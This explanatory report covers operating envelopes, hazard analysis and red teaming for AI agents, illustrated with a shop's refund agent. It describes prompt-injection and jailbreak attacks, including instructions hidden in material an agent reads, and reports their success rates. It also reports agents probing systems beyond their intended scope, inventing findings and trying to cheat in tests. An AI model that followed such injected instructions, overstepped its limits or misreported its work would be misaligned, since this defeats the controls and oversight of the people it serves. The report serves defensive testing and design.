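# Operating envelopes for AI systems: setting, enforcing and testing limits on what they can do

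## What an operating envelope is

An operating envelope is the set of actions an AI system may take and the conditions and numerical limits on those actions. The people who deploy a system set its envelope by asking how much damage it could do if it made a mistake or someone manipulated it. They then use separate software, which the system cannot change, to block any action outside the envelope.

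Envelopes matter most for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools that act on other systems. An agent is built around a language model, which on its own only produces text. Ordinary software gives the model a list of tools and checks its output for tool calls, which are requests to use a tool, for example to issue a refund or delete a file. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces its next step. A person might not act on a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's mistake can move money out of an account before anyone sees it.

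### The parts of an envelope

Suppose a shop lets an agent handle refund requests. The agent's envelope would have the following parts (the figures are invented).

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Refund an order |
| Condition | The customer paid within the last 60 days, and the money returns to the original card |
| Per-action limit | At most $100 for one refund |
| Rate limit | At most 20 refunds an hour |
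| Cumulative limit | At most $1,000 in refunds a day |

One numerical limit is not enough, because each prevents a different problem. With only the per-action and rate limits, an agent that went wrong at midnight could pay out $100 twenty times an hour for 24 hours, or $48,000. The cumulative limit cuts that to $1,000, but on its own it would let the agent send the whole $1,000 to one wrong customer in a single step. The per-action limit prevents that, and the rate limit keeps the agent from flooding the payment system with thousands of tiny refunds that together stay under $1,000. The condition about the original card prevents an outsider who gains control of the agent from sending the money to himself, which no numerical limit can do.

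The shop can choose to escalate requests that fall outside the envelope instead of refusing them. Escalation means passing the proposed action to a person, who decides whether to allow it. A customer who is owed $400 then waits for a member of staff to decide.

### The flight envelope

Aircraft engineers drew envelopes long before the idea was applied to software. The best-known one plots load factor against airspeed. The load factor, n, is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. It equals 1 in steady level flight and rises when the aircraft turns or pulls up, because the wings must then change the aircraft's path as well as hold it up. In a level turn at bank angle φ, n = 1/cos φ, so a 60-degree bank doubles the load.

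*Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a chapter of a university textbook from Embry-Riddle, explains that the boundaries of the diagram come from different kinds of failure. At low speed the wing stalls, and the stalling speed grows with the square root of n, so an aircraft in that 60-degree turn stalls at a speed about 41 percent higher than in level flight. The strength of the structure sets the upper and lower boundaries, at about +2.5 and −1.0 for a large airliner. The last boundary is a maximum speed, beyond which the aircraft may break up or go out of control. Engineers draw a region rather than just list maximum values because a speed that is safe in level flight can be unsafe in a steep turn.

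Engineers also build in a margin. The structure must withstand at least 150 percent of the load at the limit, so an airliner with a limit of 2.5 g must survive 3.75 g. The *Flight maneuvering envelope* rule in the Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer to meet the strength requirements at every combination of speed and load on and inside the boundary. The manufacturer must also use the same envelope to determine the aircraft's operating limitations, so that pilots may fly it only where it has been shown to be strong enough.

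The analogy is weaker for choosing the numerical limits. Engineers can calculate the load at which a wing will break, then confirm it by loading a test airframe on the ground. A refund agent has no comparable breaking point, so the shop has to start from the loss it is prepared to bear.

### The operational design domain

The second engineering source is the operational design domain (ODD) of a self-driving vehicle, which mainly restricts the circumstances in which the machine operates, whereas a flight envelope mainly restricts what the machine does. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the industry definition of an ODD as the set of operating conditions for which the makers designed a driving system. These can include weather, place, time of day, road type and traffic. Standardland's *ODD*, a catalogue entry for the term, gives the example of a vehicle that operates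 only within a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

Such restrictions usually reflect known weaknesses. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for carmakers, Hawkins mentions cameras that work poorly in bright, oblique sunlight and stopping distances that change on water or ice. He asks the manufacturer to show that the vehicle drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver.

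An agent needs a safe state too, and some tasks have better ones than others. When software blocks a refund, the money stays where it was. Blocking a transfer between two accounts halfway through might leave the first account debited and the second not credited, so the envelope's designers would have to decide in advance how the agent stops.

Regulators now use the ODD. Under a draft UN regulation, manufacturers would have to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026.

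### The Trail of Bits proposal

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), published by the security company Trail of Bits, proposes extending the ODD to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks across all of them. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. She proposes that assessors of AI systems likewise define the use first and assess the risks of each use separately.

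Weather and road type have little relevance to a language model, so Khlaaf replaced them with five categories: the field of application; the people involved, from end users to those whose data the system processes; the "vector", or part of the system through which harm could arise, such as its training data or interfaces; legally protected characteristics such as race and disability; and the assets at stake. Assessors consider the categories in combination and list the hazards they find. They rate each hazard on four levels of severity and five of frequency, choose measures to reduce it, and rate it again, repeating until no undesirable risk remains. One worked entry concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training data do not properly represent some groups of patients. The classifier could miss a cancer on non-white skin. Khlaaf's template rates this hazard as critical in severity and probable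 in frequency.

Khlaaf's proposal is a method for describing and assessing risk. Her "operational envelope" contains no ceilings on actions and no software to enforce them. The method also depends on likelihoods, which are hard to estimate. She leaves estimating them outside the paper's scope, arguing that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. If she is right, a safety argument that doesn't need likelihoods would be useful, and enforced limits make one possible.

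### Ability, instructions and permissions

When people discuss what an agent "can do", they may mean its ability, its instructions or its permissions. Its ability is the set of tasks the model would perform successfully if it had the means. Its instructions are the text in which a developer or user describes the task and perhaps forbids certain steps. Its permissions are the tools on its list, the accounts it can log in to and the network addresses it can reach. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing payment order but have instructions never to do so and no access to the bank account.

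An operating envelope sets what an AI system is permitted to do. These permissions are part of ordinary software, so they stay the same whatever text the model produces. Instructions, by contrast, influence a model's behaviour but don't guarantee it, and abilities change with each new model, often in ways the developer discovers only afterwards.

Andrew Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, encountered the difference at home. He built an agent to carry out reconnaissance, the first phase of a security test, in which the tester gathers information about a target. The target was a private copy of Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable web application used for training. Buchanan asked the agent to understand the application's attack surface and gave it tools for looking up addresses, sending web requests and scanning ports. The agent started investigating the public Juice Shop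 site instead. Neither the instruction nor the agent's permissions ruled this out. Buchanan solved the problem by restricting the agent to the range of network addresses inside his lab.

In the same experiment, the agent also made up plausible findings when some reconnaissance steps did not complete cleanly. Restricting addresses would not have prevented this, and Buchanan instead required the agent to return the raw output of its tools alongside its conclusions. This is one person's account of a home experiment, with no count of how often either failure occurred. But it illustrates that an envelope limits what an agent does to other systems and does not ensure that the agent's reports are true.

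Instructions are still less dependable when an outsider can add to them. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, a customer might add a line to a refund request telling the agent to approve every claim from a certain customer. The model receives both the shop's instructions and the customer's message as text, and it may act on the wrong one. The $100 limit would still apply to the resulting tool call.

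An agent's action space is everything it could do with the tools and permissions it has been given. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations, draws the same distinction. An agent that pays small refunds with nobody watching has a lot of autonomy and a small action space. One that can reach every company account but follows a fixed script has little autonomy and a large action space. The worst case is the largest loss that could follow if the system used its permissions in the most damaging way. It depends on the action space, because an agent may depart from its script. If the action space includes anything outside the envelope, the envelope is not fully enforced.

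### Why enforced limits bound the loss

The case for an operating envelope rests on a short argument. Suppose an agent could cause loss by k different routes. For each route i, enforcement software holds the daily loss to at most Cᵢ, and someone will notice and stop the agent within T days. Then

total loss ≤ T × (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ).

If refunds were the refund agent's only route to a loss and staff were away for a three-day weekend, the shop could lose at most $3,000. The formula does not include the probability that the model makes a mistake or the skill of an attacker. A more reliable model would make losses rarer but would not change the maximum. The shop can therefore know its worst case without predicting the model's behaviour, which nobody can currently do with confidence.

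Aircraft rules use similar reasoning. Designers must normally assume that a heavy airliner will meet a load factor of at least 2.5 in manoeuvres. A paragraph printed alongside the Federal Aviation Administration's *Gust and turbulence loads* (2012) lets them assume a lower value if the aircraft has design features that make it impossible to exceed that value in flight. Designers who use this paragraph do not have to predict what the pilot will do.

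The argument fails if the list of routes is incomplete. The refund agent may also be able to issue store credit, change a delivery address or e-mail customers with promises that the shop must then honour. A cap on refunds limits none of these, and each is missing from the sum. Similarly, an aircraft's recommended manoeuvring speed protects its structure from abrupt control movements, but a severe gust can still overload it, so designers treat gusts in a separate envelope, as Embry-Riddle notes. Routes that nobody has thought of are harder to deal with. Hawkins warns that a condition left out of an ODD may also drop out of the safety analysis and cause unanticipated hazards, and that none of the published checklists would claim to guarantee completeness.

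Red teaming is one way to look for missing routes. People or programs try to make a system cause a stated harm, either before it is released or while it is in use. The term comes from cybersecurity, where, according to Khlaaf, it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers came to use it to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs. For an envelope, the useful exercise is trying to cause a loss larger than the limits are supposed to permit. This can reveal gaps but can't rule them out, since the attackers may fail only because they ran out of time or ideas.

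The argument also fails if nothing enforces the limits. An instruction to the agent such as "never refund more than $100" is only a request, which the model may violate by mistake or because of prompt injection. The limit has to be set at an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that every action must pass through and that can block it. Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether pilots should be able to override such limits. On the Airbus A320, the flight-control software ignores commands that would take the aircraft past certain limits. Boeing designed the 777 so that the crew can override the limits by pushing hard enough on the controls.

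Boeing's choice reflects a real drawback of enforcement, which is that a limit also blocks the rare action that would have helped. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled out of a near-vertical dive at an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit, and damaged the tail. Strict protection would have prevented the manoeuvre that saved them. Airbus replied that its software would have kept the aircraft out of the dive. The shop has an easier choice than either manufacturer because a refund, unlike a recovery from a dive, can usually wait for a person to approve it.

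## Listing the actions and the losses they could cause

An envelope can limit only the losses that its designers have thought of, so they begin by listing what the agent can do. The example from here on is a refund agent at a busier shop than the earlier one, again with invented figures. On a normal day, the agent pays 400 refunds averaging $45, or about $18,000 in total, and 99 percent of them are for $300 or less. The shop can recover 80 percent of any money the agent wrongly refunds to the card used for the purchase. It is willing to bear $5,000 a day in residual loss, which is the loss left after it recovers what it can.

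### The inventory

The people who deploy the agent first write down every tool and permission it has. They should work from the software's configuration, because a description of the agent's job leaves out actions it can take that nobody intended. One tool may allow several actions, and each needs its own line. A tool called "update order", for instance, might let the agent change the delivery address and add store credit.

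They then answer four questions about each action: whom it could harm, how much they could lose, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it first.

| Action | Who could lose, and how much | Can anyone undo it? | Could a person review it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund to the original card | The shop, up to the largest sum the payment system accepts | The shop recovers 80 percent | Only the largest refunds |
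| Refund to another card or account | The shop, up to the same sum | Assume not | Yes, if such requests are rare |
| Add store credit | The shop, up to the value of the credit | Yes, until the customer spends it | Only large credits |
| Change a delivery address | The customer or the shop, up to the value of the parcel | Yes, until the parcel leaves | Yes, if such requests are rare |
| Read a customer's record | The customer, whose details could leak | No, once an outsider has seen them | No, since every request requires it |
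| E-mail a customer | The shop, which may have to honour a promise | No | Only a sample |

The second column should show the largest amount the tool would accept. The agent's average refund is $45, but if the payment system doesn't check a refund against the original order, a single call could send $45,000.

The last column depends on staff time. If a check takes two minutes, checking all 400 daily refunds would take more than 13 hours. About four refunds a day exceed $300, and checking only those would take eight minutes. Reviewers also become less careful when they have too much to approve. IMDA warns that people who must continuously oversee an agent can develop alert fatigue and start to trust the system too readily.

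Some actions can be removed from the list altogether. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. A coding assistant that already has up-to-date software documentation, for example, may not need to search the web. The refund agent doesn't need to change delivery addresses, and removing that ability is simpler than limiting it. Listing actions is harder for agents inside vendors' products, because the buyer may not know everything they can do. The drug company MSD, the subject of a case study in IMDA's framework, confines such agents to the vendor's own product by default, because they may not have been thoroughly tested across several companies' systems.

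### Singapore's risk factors

Version 1.5 of the framework, which IMDA published in May 2026, contains a list of factors that can help with filling in the table. Five of them affect how severe the harm would be:

- how much error the field tolerates, and how many important processes depend on the agent
- whether the agent can see sensitive data, which is worse if it also has a memory that persists between sessions
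- whether it can reach systems outside the organisation
- whether it can change data or only read it, and how many kinds of action it has
- whether people can easily reverse what it does

On the last factor, IMDA points out that an action may create obligations to others, such as through a contract or a sale. An agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time, but it cannot take back an e-mail it sent to an outside party.

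Another five factors affect how likely harm is: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its exposure to outside systems, its dependence on a third-party provider, and the complexity of the whole system, for instance when several agents hand work to one another. Access to outside systems affects both the severity and the likelihood of harm. An agent that sends data to other companies' services may leak the data or overload those services, and an agent that reads the web is more exposed to prompt injection.

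The severity factors matter more than the likelihood factors for an envelope, because the upper bound on losses doesn't depend on probability. A low likelihood of error therefore doesn't justify a looser limit. Likelihood is more useful for deciding whether to use an agent at all, and IMDA notes that a fixed, rule-based workflow suits some tasks better. The framework has no scale for combining the factors, so two organisations could assess the same agent and reach different conclusions.

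### How Dayos sorted its help-desk tickets

Dayos, a company in Singapore that automates business software, went further and used its answers to set permissions. It replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent that reads every internal request, judges its urgency and complexity, and either resolves it or sends it to a person. Before the launch, according to the case study IMDA published, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake by the agent would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

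| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Proposes a solution and adjusts it until the user is satisfied, with no engineer involved |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to data mappings, failed connections between systems | Checks logs, looks for the probable cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
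| 3: high severity, limited reversibility | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In tier 1, the agent records its reasoning and a confidence score for every action, and a reviewer audits some of these records biweekly. Dayos plans to reconsider some tier 3 actions as safeguards improve. The company retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. These figures don't measure safety, and the case study doesn't report the number of errors in any tier.

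Dayos reasons that tier 1 errors do no lasting damage because every action in the tier is reversible, but this is doubtful for password resets. An impostor who obtains one can read an employee's files before anyone notices, and the IT department can reset the password again but can't undo the disclosure. The question about undoing an action should therefore also cover its consequences.

The tiers also depend on classifying tickets correctly. An access request (tier 1) can look much like a change to permissions (tier 3). If the agent holds the permissions for tier 3 work, a single misread ticket could lead it to make a change that Dayos meant to reserve for people. Dayos can rule that out only by withholding those permissions from the agent.

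### Working back from a loss

An inventory lists actions one at a time, so it can miss losses that arise from a combination of them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an e-mail. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals what the appointment is for in its e-mail to the user's colleagues, even though every tool worked properly and nobody attacked the system.

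System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, starts from the losses and works back to the actions that could cause them. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as any outcome that is unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, from a death to a leak of information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst. At a nuclear plant, for example, the release of radioactive material is a hazard because the engineers can control it, whereas they can't control the wind or the location of the nearest city. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum distance apart.

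The definition of a hazard assumes the worst conditions, so analysts don't have to estimate how likely those conditions are. This makes STPA a good match for enforced limits. Researchers have begun to apply it to advanced AI. The 2026 paper *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* identifies eight hazards and derives constraints by inverting them.

The analysts next draw a diagram showing the system's controllers, the commands they give and the information they get back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes. At the shop, managers set rules for the agent, the agent sends refund requests to the payment system, and the payment system reports what it has paid.

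The analysts then consider how each command could go wrong, and *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists four ways. It may be dangerous to give the command, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. The analysts turn each danger they find into a rule about what the controller must or must not do. Finally, they look for circumstances in which the controller might break each rule.

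The shop's managers want to avoid unrecoverable losses of more than $5,000 a day. The hazard is that the shop pays people it owes nothing. The command to examine is "issue a refund". Three unsafe actions follow.

1. The agent sends a refund to a card or account other than the one that paid. A mistaken $300 refund to the original card costs the shop $60 after recovery, but the same refund to a stranger's account could cost the full $300. The constraint is that every refund must return to the original card.
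2. The agent pays one very large refund that the shop does not owe. A misplaced decimal point could cause this, and so could a false claim. The constraint is that the agent must not pay a refund above a fixed amount unless a person approves it.
3. The agent keeps paying wrong refunds of ordinary size. It may have misread the returns policy, or a fraudster may have found a form of words that works. Every payment could go to the original card and stay below the fixed amount, yet the losses would add up. The constraint is that the day's refunds must not exceed a total that keeps the residual loss within $5,000.

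The fixed amount and the daily total still need numbers, which the shop can work out from its own figures.

Withholding a refund can also do harm, since a customer may never receive the $40 the shop owes her. A ceiling can't prevent this, so the shop would need a rule that requires an action, for instance that the agent must escalate any request it has not settled within a day. Doshi and colleagues arrive at a similar rule for the calendar agent. Using their adaptation of STPA, they list everyone the agent affects, identify what each of them values, and treat the opposite of each value as a possible loss. People invited to a meeting value prompt news of changes, so the agent must e-mail every attendee immediately after changing an event. Software can check this from the order of the tool calls.

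Their privacy rule, which forbids e-mails that contain details of events the recipient is not attending, is harder to check. Applying it requires identifying which data are private. Labelling data by hand is laborious and inferring the labels is unreliable, so Doshi and colleagues propose that every tool should supply labels with its data. They tested the idea on a formal model of the tools. The analysis program quickly found ways for private data to leak into an e-mail when the model had no rules, but it found none with the rules in place. The test did not involve a running agent.

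Leveson and Thomas, who advocate STPA, claim that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, and that it cost much less. Others have found it more demanding. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it as labour-intensive. For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis of a text-to-image system, and the paper warns that results can change drastically depending on which part of the system is studied. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares standard STPA with an extended version that also covers how developers build the model. The standard version found only some of the hazards, but the extended version took longer.

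Ten or twelve hours is not much time to spend analysing an agent that handles $18,000 a day. A shop could save those hours by asking a language model to do the analysis, but this adds risk. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to tools of this kind and finds that they introduce hazards of their own. For example, someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system.

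### Failure analysis and threat modelling

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts break a system into parts or steps and work out how each could go wrong. They rank the failures by a risk priority number, conventionally the product of scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) contrasts FMEA with STPA, which doesn't concentrate on failures or their likelihood.

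FMEA would be useful for the software around the refund agent. For example, if the payment system pays a refund but its confirmation gets lost, the agent tries again and the customer receives the money twice. An analyst who asks what happens when a confirmation fails to arrive will find this problem quickly.

The method is much less useful when every part works as specified. Leveson and Thomas describe how NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost. The sensors on its landing legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could expect this, but the software requirements didn't mention it. The software took the signals for a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Slides published by INCOSE, the professional society for systems engineers, associate FMEA with cases that are "unreliable but not unsafe" and STPA with those that are "unsafe but not unreliable". A refund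 tool that stops working at noon belongs in the first group, and one that promptly pays a fraudster belongs in the second.

Khlaaf also objects to using FMEA on AI for another reason. Hardware parts fail at random and at rates that engineers can measure, but software failures come from the software's design and recur whenever the same conditions do, so a frequency score for them has little basis. If she is right, the shop should use FMEA on its servers and network connections but not on the language model.

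In threat modelling, analysts work out, step by step, how an attacker could compromise the system. IMDA lists three common threats to agents: memory poisoning, in which someone plants false information in what the agent stores for later; misuse of its tools; and abuse of its privileges. It recommends supplementing threat modelling with taint tracing. Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI*, a law firm's summary of guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency, defines taint tracing as tracking how untrusted data moves through a system.

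At the shop, the trace starts with the customer's message, which enters the model's input and can affect everything the model produces afterwards, including the amount of a refund and the card number. The shop needs customers' messages, but it can have the payment software take the card number from the order record, which the message never reaches. An attacker could then still influence the amount of the refund, but not which card receives it.

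Threat modelling alone would have missed the calendar agent's e-mail, because there was no attacker. Khlaaf explains that security work protects a system from its surroundings, while safety work prevents the system from harming them. She recommends making threat modelling part of a wider safety analysis that treats each threat as a kind of hazard. The refund analysis shows that this is practical, because a fraudster and a misread returns policy can both lead to a long run of wrong refunds, and the same cap on the daily total limits the loss from either.

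### When the list can't be complete

Even a short list of actions allows a huge number of sequences. The refund agent's inventory lists six actions. If the agent can choose any of them at each step, a ten-step task can follow 6¹⁰ different sequences, or about 60 million, before counting different amounts and messages.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how to test agents that would help commanders plan operations and assign units. Testers can't try every input to a system, so for ordinary software they divide the inputs into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour and test one example from each. This method is less reliable for agents because testers have to judge a whole sequence of steps, and two similar requests can lead to very different sequences.

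In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes two reassignments. One would move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. The other would take away the unit screening the main force an hour before that force goes into action. A tester might put both in the class "reassign a unit", test only the maintenance case and miss the dangerous one. A complete list of units would not help, because the danger comes from moving the screening unit just before the main force goes into action.

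Sometimes even the list of actions isn't fixed. Richard and colleagues point out that some agents can gain tools or bring in other agents after testers have approved them. IMDA describes computer-use agents, which operate a computer and browser directly and can do anything on them that a person could. The shop can learn very little about its possible losses from an inventory entry like "uses a browser".

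Richard and colleagues propose that testers declare an envelope and sample from it. The envelope describes the agent's role and the conditions in which people will rely on it, much like the operational design domain of a self-driving car. Testers can then say what share of the declared conditions they have covered, which they can't do for all possible behaviour because nobody knows the total.

The shop could declare four ranges of order value, three payment methods, five kinds of claim, and customer messages with or without hidden instructions. That makes 120 combinations, and testing each one ten times would take 1,200 runs. The results would show how the agent behaves under those conditions, but not how it would handle a sixth kind of claim.

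Richard and colleagues acknowledge two difficulties in moving this approach from driving to war. A carmaker can state the weather, road types and speeds in advance, but military conditions are hard to specify this way. Military systems also face an enemy trying to defeat them. The proposal has not been tested in military use. Richard and colleagues infer the problems they describe from published testing practices and the properties of agents, without experiments, and secret military programmes may already have dealt with some of these problems.

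A refund desk is an easier case. Doshi and colleagues argue that narrow agents are more feasible to secure because their developers can state precisely what they must not do. A daily cap on total refunds also applies to all 60 million sequences, so the shop doesn't need to list them. But it does need a complete list of the ways money can leave. Sampling from declared conditions can't show that this list is complete, and fraudsters have good reason to look for anything it omits.

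## Finding worst cases by red teaming

An inventory and a hazard analysis depend on what people believe about their system, and some of those beliefs will be wrong. The shop might assume that its payment software checks every refund against the order. A red team tests such assumptions by trying to cause the largest loss it can, preferably by a route missing from the list.

### The procedure

The red team starts from a loss that the shop wants to avoid, such as refunding more than a customer paid, and works back to ways of causing it. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, based on tests at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend this order because they think it is more likely to produce findings that matter in practice than starting from a list of attack techniques. They also report that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated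 ones, which are expensive and usually require full access to the model. A shop can therefore begin without machine learning specialists.

The team next decides what its imagined attacker can access and how much effort he can put in. He might be a customer with one order, a fraudster with fifty accounts, or a supplier whose product descriptions the agent reads. The limit on his effort can be a number of attempts, hours of work or a sum of money. The effort an attack takes is also worth recording. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safety rules on many topics. The time rose from minutes to several hours over successive models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, though AISI still found a way past the protections of every system it tested.

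The team then attacks a closed copy of the whole system, including its real tools. The payment software is the same version the shop uses, but it holds test accounts and has no connection to a bank. Attacking only the language model would miss flaws in the software around it. In a Microsoft video-processing product, for example, Bullwinkel's team found an outdated software component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems.

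Attackers can also combine flaws. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two software vulnerabilities that the testers at first thought other protections made impossible to exploit. When they combined these with a prompt injection, they took control of the computer systems available to the agent in about half of their attempts.

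People and programs do different parts of red teaming. Microsoft's red team built PyRIT, a program that generates attacks, varies them and scores the replies. It can repeat each attack many times, which is useful because a model may respond differently to the same text. Bullwinkel and colleagues still rely on people to decide which risks to pursue, to combine weaknesses in several parts of a system, and to judge results in specialised fields such as medicine.

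Finally, the team records the largest loss it reached, the number of attempts and successes, and the conditions of the test. Developers have not always published all of this. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of six exercises on well-known models, notes that company teams do not disclose all their methods. A reader who doesn't know what access and budget the attacker had can't tell whether a low success rate reflects a strong system or a weak attack.

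### Why a success rate cannot set a limit

Suppose the shop's red team makes 200 attempts at each of three aims, with these invented results.

| Attacker's aim | Successes in 200 attempts | Largest loss from one success |
|---|---|---|
| Store credit for a false complaint | 60 | $20 |
| A second refund for the same order | 12 | $280 |
| A refund larger than the order | 1 | $45,000 |

The attack success rate over all 600 attempts is about 12 percent. If the shop stopped the agent from giving store credit, the rate would fall to about 2 percent, but the worst case would still be $45,000. Even after recovering 80 percent of that, the shop would lose $9,000, more than the $5,000 a day it is willing to lose.

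Real tests have the same problem. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, attacks across five tasks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. One task was to send a harmless e-mail to a stranger, and another was to steal the user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Data theft had a low success rate, but CAISI warns against dismissing it for that reason. Getting an agent to run a malicious program was both easy and dangerous, because the program could enable many further attacks.

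The rate also depends on how often the attacker can try. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one success is 39 percent after 100 attempts and 99 percent after 1,000. Real attempts don't follow the formula exactly. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent, whereas the formula would give almost 100. Some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others succeeded quickly. A shop therefore has to measure the effect of repetition, because it can't calculate that effect from an average success rate.

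### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Testers often run a fixed set of known attacks against each new system. This takes little effort and makes models easy to compare, but developers can train a model to resist known attacks, and a real attacker can invent new ones.

CAISI measured how much more often attacks succeed when testers tailor them to a model. It used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated workplaces and attacks from researchers at ETH Zurich, to test an agent built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Testers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for this model using one sample of tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings besides the one they were designed for. The model dates from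 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but they show that testing with a fixed set of attacks can badly underestimate an attacker who adapts.

Public competitions attract many such attackers. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan offered $171,800 in prizes for making agents break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 succeeded, and participants repeatedly got all 22 models tested to break their rules.

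In that competition, attacks hidden in material an agent read succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed into the chat. When the aim was a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 percent. A red team that only chats with the refund agent could therefore miss the agent's greatest weakness, so the team should also plant instructions in receipts, order notes and anything else the agent reads.

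*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition that focused on hidden instructions. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded against all of them, at rates from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

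Those rates depend on which attempts are counted and what counts as success. The participants succeeded in 3.2 percent of all attempts but in 12.8 percent of the attempts they submitted for judging. Requiring the harm to be concealed also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, nearly twice its headline rate. The higher figure matters to a shop, which loses its money whether or not the agent admits to the payment.

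The test conditions also made attacks easier than in real life in some ways and harder in others. Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to bring about, advantages most criminals would not have. But they had only one turn to attack. Many of the tools were simulated, so the results can't show whether a real payment system would have accepted the agent's request.

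An attack that beats one system can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and found that they worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Variants of a single template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The shop might face an attack developed against another company's agent, so it should add published attacks to its own tests.

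Newer models are better at resisting hidden instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, which means 0.21 percent of attacks still succeeded. At that rate, if every one of the refund agent's 400 daily requests contained an attack, about six a week would succeed. The figure may also overstate the model's resistance, because OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and then used GPT-Red's evaluations to measure the result. A different attacker might succeed more often.

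For jailbreaks, OpenAI also reports a stricter measure, in which the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts by an attacker who adapts to its answers. This is closer to what the shop needs, because a fraudster has to succeed only once, but it still counts failures rather than dollars lost.

### Losses without an attacker

AI systems can cause harm even when nobody is attacking them. Bullwinkel and colleagues play ordinary users as well as criminals, and they argue that harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident. An agent may also exceed its scope to finish a task. OpenAI now plans its safeguards against severe cyber harm to cover both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model.

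AISI regularly sees the second problem in its hacking exercises, in which a model must find hidden text in a simulated system without breaking stated rules. The Decoder reports that all five models in one set of tests tried to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4.

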